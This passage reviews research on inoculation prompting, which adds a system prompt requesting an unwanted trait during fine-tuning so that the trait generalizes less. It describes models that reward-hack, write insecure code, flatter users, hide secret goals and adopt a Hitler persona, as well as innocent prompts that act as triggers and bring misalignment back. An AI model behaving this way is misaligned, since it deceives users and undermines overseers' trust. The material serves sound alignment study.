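Tan and colleagues took short math problems and rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters, without changing the math. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers used both Spanish and capitals, even in reply to unrelated chat requests. Suppose a developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. The method has three steps:

1. Add the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." to every training example, and leave the questions and answers unchanged.
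2. Fine-tune the model as usual.
3. Remove the prompt and use the model normally.

The resulting model almost never spoke Spanish, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model used almost no capitals and still spoke Spanish. Every training answer had both traits, so only the prompt could have separated them. Asking for Spanish in training also reduced the use of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

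In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without a system prompt, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French without a system prompt. This is less surprising, because the training data now paired Spanish with the prompt and French with its absence.

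### Results on flawed data

The same approach works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment in all three cases. When the prompt was removed, the models still wrote insecure code or hacked rewards, perhaps because the prompt described general malice rather than the specific behavior.

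Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed data. For each, they measured how strongly candidate prompts brought out the flaw before training and how well the same prompts worked as inoculation. The table shows the correlation between the two measures.

| Flaw in the training data | What the training prompt asked for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
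| High ratings for every restaurant review that mentions ambiance | Higher ratings for such reviews | 0.90 |
| Praise for users whose math is always correct | Behaving as if the user is correct | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but rude replies from Reddit | A mean reply | 0.69 |

Well-chosen prompts reduced the flaw in all four cases and largely preserved what the researchers wanted the model to learn. In the coding experiment, Qwen2-7B was better at writing correct solutions after training than before with two of the four inoculation prompts, even though every training example was a hack. The examples presumably still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

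Given these correlations, a developer can screen prompts with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted trait most. But small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. In preliminary experiments with the code and Reddit data, inoculation also seemed to weaken as training continued.

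### Use in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in a production environment. The researchers used the same prompt when the model generated its answers and when they trained it, then tested it without the prompt. When they instead added the prompt to finished episodes and fine-tuned on the result, it didn't prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests.

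*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites later work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the answers already exist, but in reinforcement learning the model explores under the prompt, so a prompt that permits hacking can lead it to find more hacks, as Riché and colleagues point out.

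### Two explanations

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works because the prompt already brings out the trait. The training answers are then more likely under the model, so training would change its behavior in other contexts less. Their evidence is that the prompt's meaning mattered. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, while a similarly worded prompt saying only that the model writes code for users did not.

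They also gave meaningless prompts a meaning by first training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." and in capitals when told "You are Alice.", with ordinary English answers under a helpful-assistant prompt. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob." then worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit request to speak Spanish. "You are Alice." was less effective against capitals, for unclear reasons.

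The rival explanation is conditionalization, in which the model ties the traits it learns to a pattern in the training inputs. On this view, the prompt works because it is always present in training and absent afterward, and the instruction it contains doesn't matter. In their pure forms, the two explanations make different predictions.

| Test | If the prompt must bring out the trait | If any fixed prompt becomes a cue |
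|---|---|---|
| Train under an irrelevant fixed prompt | Neither trait weakens | Both traits weaken |
| Train under thousands of rephrasings of the request | The unwanted trait stays weak | Both traits return |
| Measure the wanted trait after ordinary inoculation | It stays strong | It weakens too |

Both effects can occur together, and the two-weight model from the discussion of single-context training can include both. Let e be the amount by which the prompt raises a trait's logit before training. Training then has to supply only the remaining 8 − e, and without the prompt the logit ends at

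−4 + (8 − e)/(1 + a²).

Again, *a* measures how distinctive the prompt is, so *a* is the same for both traits, while *e* is positive only for the trait that the prompt requests. Rephrasing the prompt lowers *a* because no wording recurs throughout the data. The table shows how often each trait would appear after the developer removes the prompt.

| Training prompt | a | e | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait |
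|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland and irrelevant | 1/3 | 0 | 96% | 96% |
| Distinctive and irrelevant | 2 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| Fixed, strong request | 2 | 6 | 3% | 8% |
| Fixed, weak request | 2 | 3 | 5% | 8% |
| Rephrased, strong request | 1/3 | 6 | 10% | 96% |
| Rephrased, weak request | 1/3 | 3 | 62% | 96% |

With a fixed prompt, the rate of the unwanted trait is 3% for strong requests and 5% for weak ones. When the prompt is rephrased, the rates rise to 10% and 62%. If a trait comes back after rephrasing, a developer therefore has some reason to think that the original prompt worked mainly as a cue. This assumes that the rephrasings bring out the trait as strongly as the original, which the developer can check on the untrained model.

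### Irrelevant and rephrased prompts in seven setups

Riché and Warncke ran these tests in seven setups from the two original papers. They used fixed inoculation prompts, irrelevant prompts such as a fact about honey or Venus, and in most cases several thousand rephrasings. The table shows how clearly each effect appeared.

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts weakened a trait | Inoculation also weakened the wanted trait | Effect of rephrasing |
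|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Wanted trait mostly returned, unwanted trait rose slightly |
| Spanish and capitals | No, traits spread more | Strong | Both returned |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Wanted trait mostly returned, little protection remained |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Protection disappeared |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Most of the protection disappeared |
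| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Code that passes only visible tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In the setups with medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking, the "wanted" trait was the narrow behavior in the data and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. These are hard to separate because the first causes the second. When the researchers added citing sources as an independent wanted trait in the medical and Reddit data, inoculation strengthened that trait. They suspect that misalignment had been suppressing the citations.

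These results contradict both pure explanations. The prompt doesn't have to bring out the trait, since a fact about honey also had an effect and inoculation weakened the wanted trait too. Nor is any fixed prompt enough, since irrelevant prompts weakened the traits inconsistently. In the medical setup, for example, an irrelevant chess player persona reduced misalignment but not the bad advice.

The individual results are uncertain because each came from a single training run on a model weaker than GPT-4.1. The prompt about a malicious assistant, which had worked on GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, didn't work in Riché and Warncke's version of that setup. Only a direct request for insecure code worked, and that prompt may have left the model with almost nothing to learn.

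The original papers found that irrelevant prompts had much less effect. In the coding experiments of Wichers and colleagues, four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, did far worse than requests for hacks. But another of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that the prompt must already bring out the trait. None of their prompts made Qwen2-7B hack before training, because it was a base model that didn't reliably follow instructions, yet the prompts still worked.

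Riché and Warncke combine the two explanations in a way that could account for this. The model easily connects a prompt that describes the unwanted trait with the trait itself, so early in training it learns to show the trait under that prompt. Once it does, the examples no longer train it to show the trait everywhere. The wanted trait has no such connection to the prompt, so the model shows it more widely. On this account, the prompt doesn't have to bring out the unwanted trait before training, though it helps if it does.

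A larger experiment also suggests that a prompt's meaning matters. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 18,447 examples of risky advice. A system prompt that put the model in an unexplained "quarantine" mode didn't reduce misalignment. Other copies of the model had first trained on documents describing this mode as one where AI systems misbehave for research purposes. Without the prompt, one of these copies gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't trained on the documents. Its misalignment rate on other tests was 17%, compared with 41%.

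Ordinary inoculation did even better on risky advice and about equally well on broader misalignment, although O'Brien and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the prompt. Rephrasing therefore doesn't always undo the protection. Each paraphrase recurred almost 300 times, whereas Riché and Warncke used thousands of versions. But the constant quarantine prompt recurred in every example and didn't help until the model had learned what it meant, so recurrence alone probably doesn't explain the protection. Midtraining was also less reliable than ordinary inoculation, and its results did not carry over well to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

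### Harmless prompts that bring the trait back

Both explanations allow the unwanted trait to survive under the training prompt, but other prompts can also bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models became misaligned again even under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code misbehaved under these prompts.

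In the experiment with Hitler's biography, inoculation made models less likely to adopt Hitler's persona by default and more likely to adopt it under the training prompt. The inoculation prompt told models to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When questions used the answer format of the training data, models trained without this prompt claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers. Most models trained with it almost never did so in the same test, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored the prompt. Misaligned answers to general questions changed less, from 11% without inoculation to 6% with it, and to 13% with the prompt restored.

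Varying the wording of the request may not prevent such triggers. The insecure-code research included a dataset in which users ask, in many different phrasings, for vulnerable code for teaching purposes. Models trained on it had seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues retested them with questions placed inside a note about preparing class materials, which also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. Despite the varied wording, GPT-4.1 had connected the misbehavior with an educational purpose. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

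### Training on the model's own answers

In these experiments the training answers came from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it has just produced. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this difference explains the better results at Anthropic. They asked GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same request in the prompt. They discarded answers containing any word that begins with "a", so that the model would still have something to learn. They trained a second copy on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B.

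Under the exact training prompt, the copy trained on its own answers was misaligned on general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the other copy. The copy trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under a similar harmless prompt or one asking for correct answers. This fits the idea that surprising answers cause more general change, since a model's own answers are less surprising to it. In a variation of the experiment, this training substantially improved DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

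Reasoning may also reduce misalignment, because a model that writes "the user wants a wrong answer" before giving one has stated an innocent reason for it. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from Qwen's wrong answers, misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4%. It was 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before answering and the training data included the reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers deleted that reasoning and kept only the answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the different answers or the empty reasoning tags left in the data.

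The behavior itself may explain the remaining difference from Anthropic's results. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when pretraining has already linked a behavior strongly with malice, as it has for Hitler but probably not for reward hacking. Their results with GPT-4.1 fit this pattern, but they come from different datasets and measures, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

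### Prompts that ask for a good trait

If requesting a behavior in the training prompt reduces how far that behavior generalizes, it should also block the spread of good behavior. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested this for honesty in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model secret goals in longer tasks, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, and told it never to reveal them. When questioned, the trained model disclosed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model disclosed none.

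The researchers then repeated the training under different system prompts. An instruction to admit factual errors, the behavior shown in the examples, eliminated the disclosures in two of four tasks, and in three when the model also had a harmless cover story to offer. Inoculation predicts this because the instruction could already account for each confession, so the training would do less to make the model honest in general.

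A prompt describing an uncompromisingly honest assistant had the opposite effect in two of the four tasks, where the model disclosed more than it did after training without a prompt. If generalization depended only on surprise, a prompt forbidding the model to admit errors should have increased disclosure the most, because it made every confession unexpected, but it increased disclosure in only one task. Li and colleagues call the results mixed and recommend testing each prompt separately.

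The difference may arise because the broad prompt describes a character who would also confess in other situations, while the narrow one describes a rule about factual errors. An honest character is also close to the default persona, so what the model learns under the broad prompt may generalize more easily. Neither explanation has been tested directly here. Until then, a developer who wants a good behavior to generalize should avoid a training prompt that spells out that behavior.

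### Adding contrast to inoculation

Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt above every example, so no example shows the wanted trait without it. Stratified inoculation, a method from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, adds such examples. It assumes that the developer can confidently identify a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. In the main experiments, these examples made up 5% of the data and were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training. They appeared under varied prompts, including neutral prompts, unrelated prompts and negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

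Compared with ordinary inoculation, this reduced leakage in all six combinations of model and traits and, on average, preserved more of the wanted trait. To test whether the extra clean examples alone explained the improvement, the researchers repeated them equally often under the inoculation prompt. That helped less, so the contrast between prompts mattered. Using a single helpful-assistant prompt for the clean examples also helped on average, but it increased leakage in a setup where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, and varied prompts worked better there.

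The clean examples have to show the wanted trait as well as the absence of the unwanted one. A model trained on French answers in capitals, with clean examples that had neither trait, used hardly any French by default. Mistaking flawed examples for clean ones raised leakage substantially, because it teaches the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, while the opposite error did little harm. A developer should therefore select only examples they are sure about, even if few remain, since a clean set of just 1% was useful when repeated.

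### Replacing the prompt with something users can't type

Stratified inoculation still leaves the unwanted trait available to anyone who types the training prompt. *Inoculation Adapters*, by Riché and colleagues, replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights. The developer trains these weights to produce the unwanted trait, then freezes them and keeps them attached while training a second set on the flawed data. After training, the developer discards the first set. The trait did not return under the negated, similar or keyword prompts that had triggered it after ordinary inoculation.

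This version also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one experiment, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model didn't know. Inoculation prompts didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, while the adapters let it learn French without reliably learning the cipher. However, the simplest adapter preserved less of the wanted trait than a prompt did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength preserved more but allowed some triggers to return.

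Adapters allow a cleaner test of the two explanations. Training with a frozen adapter with random weights, which is as constant as any prompt, had no more effect than ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait weakened both traits somewhat, and the right adapter weakened the unwanted trait most. So constancy alone had no added effect in these experiments, but a recognizable context produced some conditionalization even when it was irrelevant.

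Africa and Holmes use a single token, newly added to the model's vocabulary, as the inoculation prompt. They first teach the frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then train with the token as the inoculation prompt, alongside clean examples under other prompts, and remove it before release. On models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, prompting with an English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after inoculation with the new token. Default leakage was similar for the two methods.

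Their analysis supports the view that inoculation hides a trait behind an input rather than deleting it. Using the models' weights, they ran an automated search for system prompts that would bring the trait back. The search recovered it almost as fully as after stratified inoculation in one model and about half as fully in another, but failed in the third. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on the missing token to stop others from eliciting the behavior. The method also failed to prevent flattery. One model endorsed users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time by default, compared with 29.8% without any inoculation and 17.7% with the ordinary stratified method.
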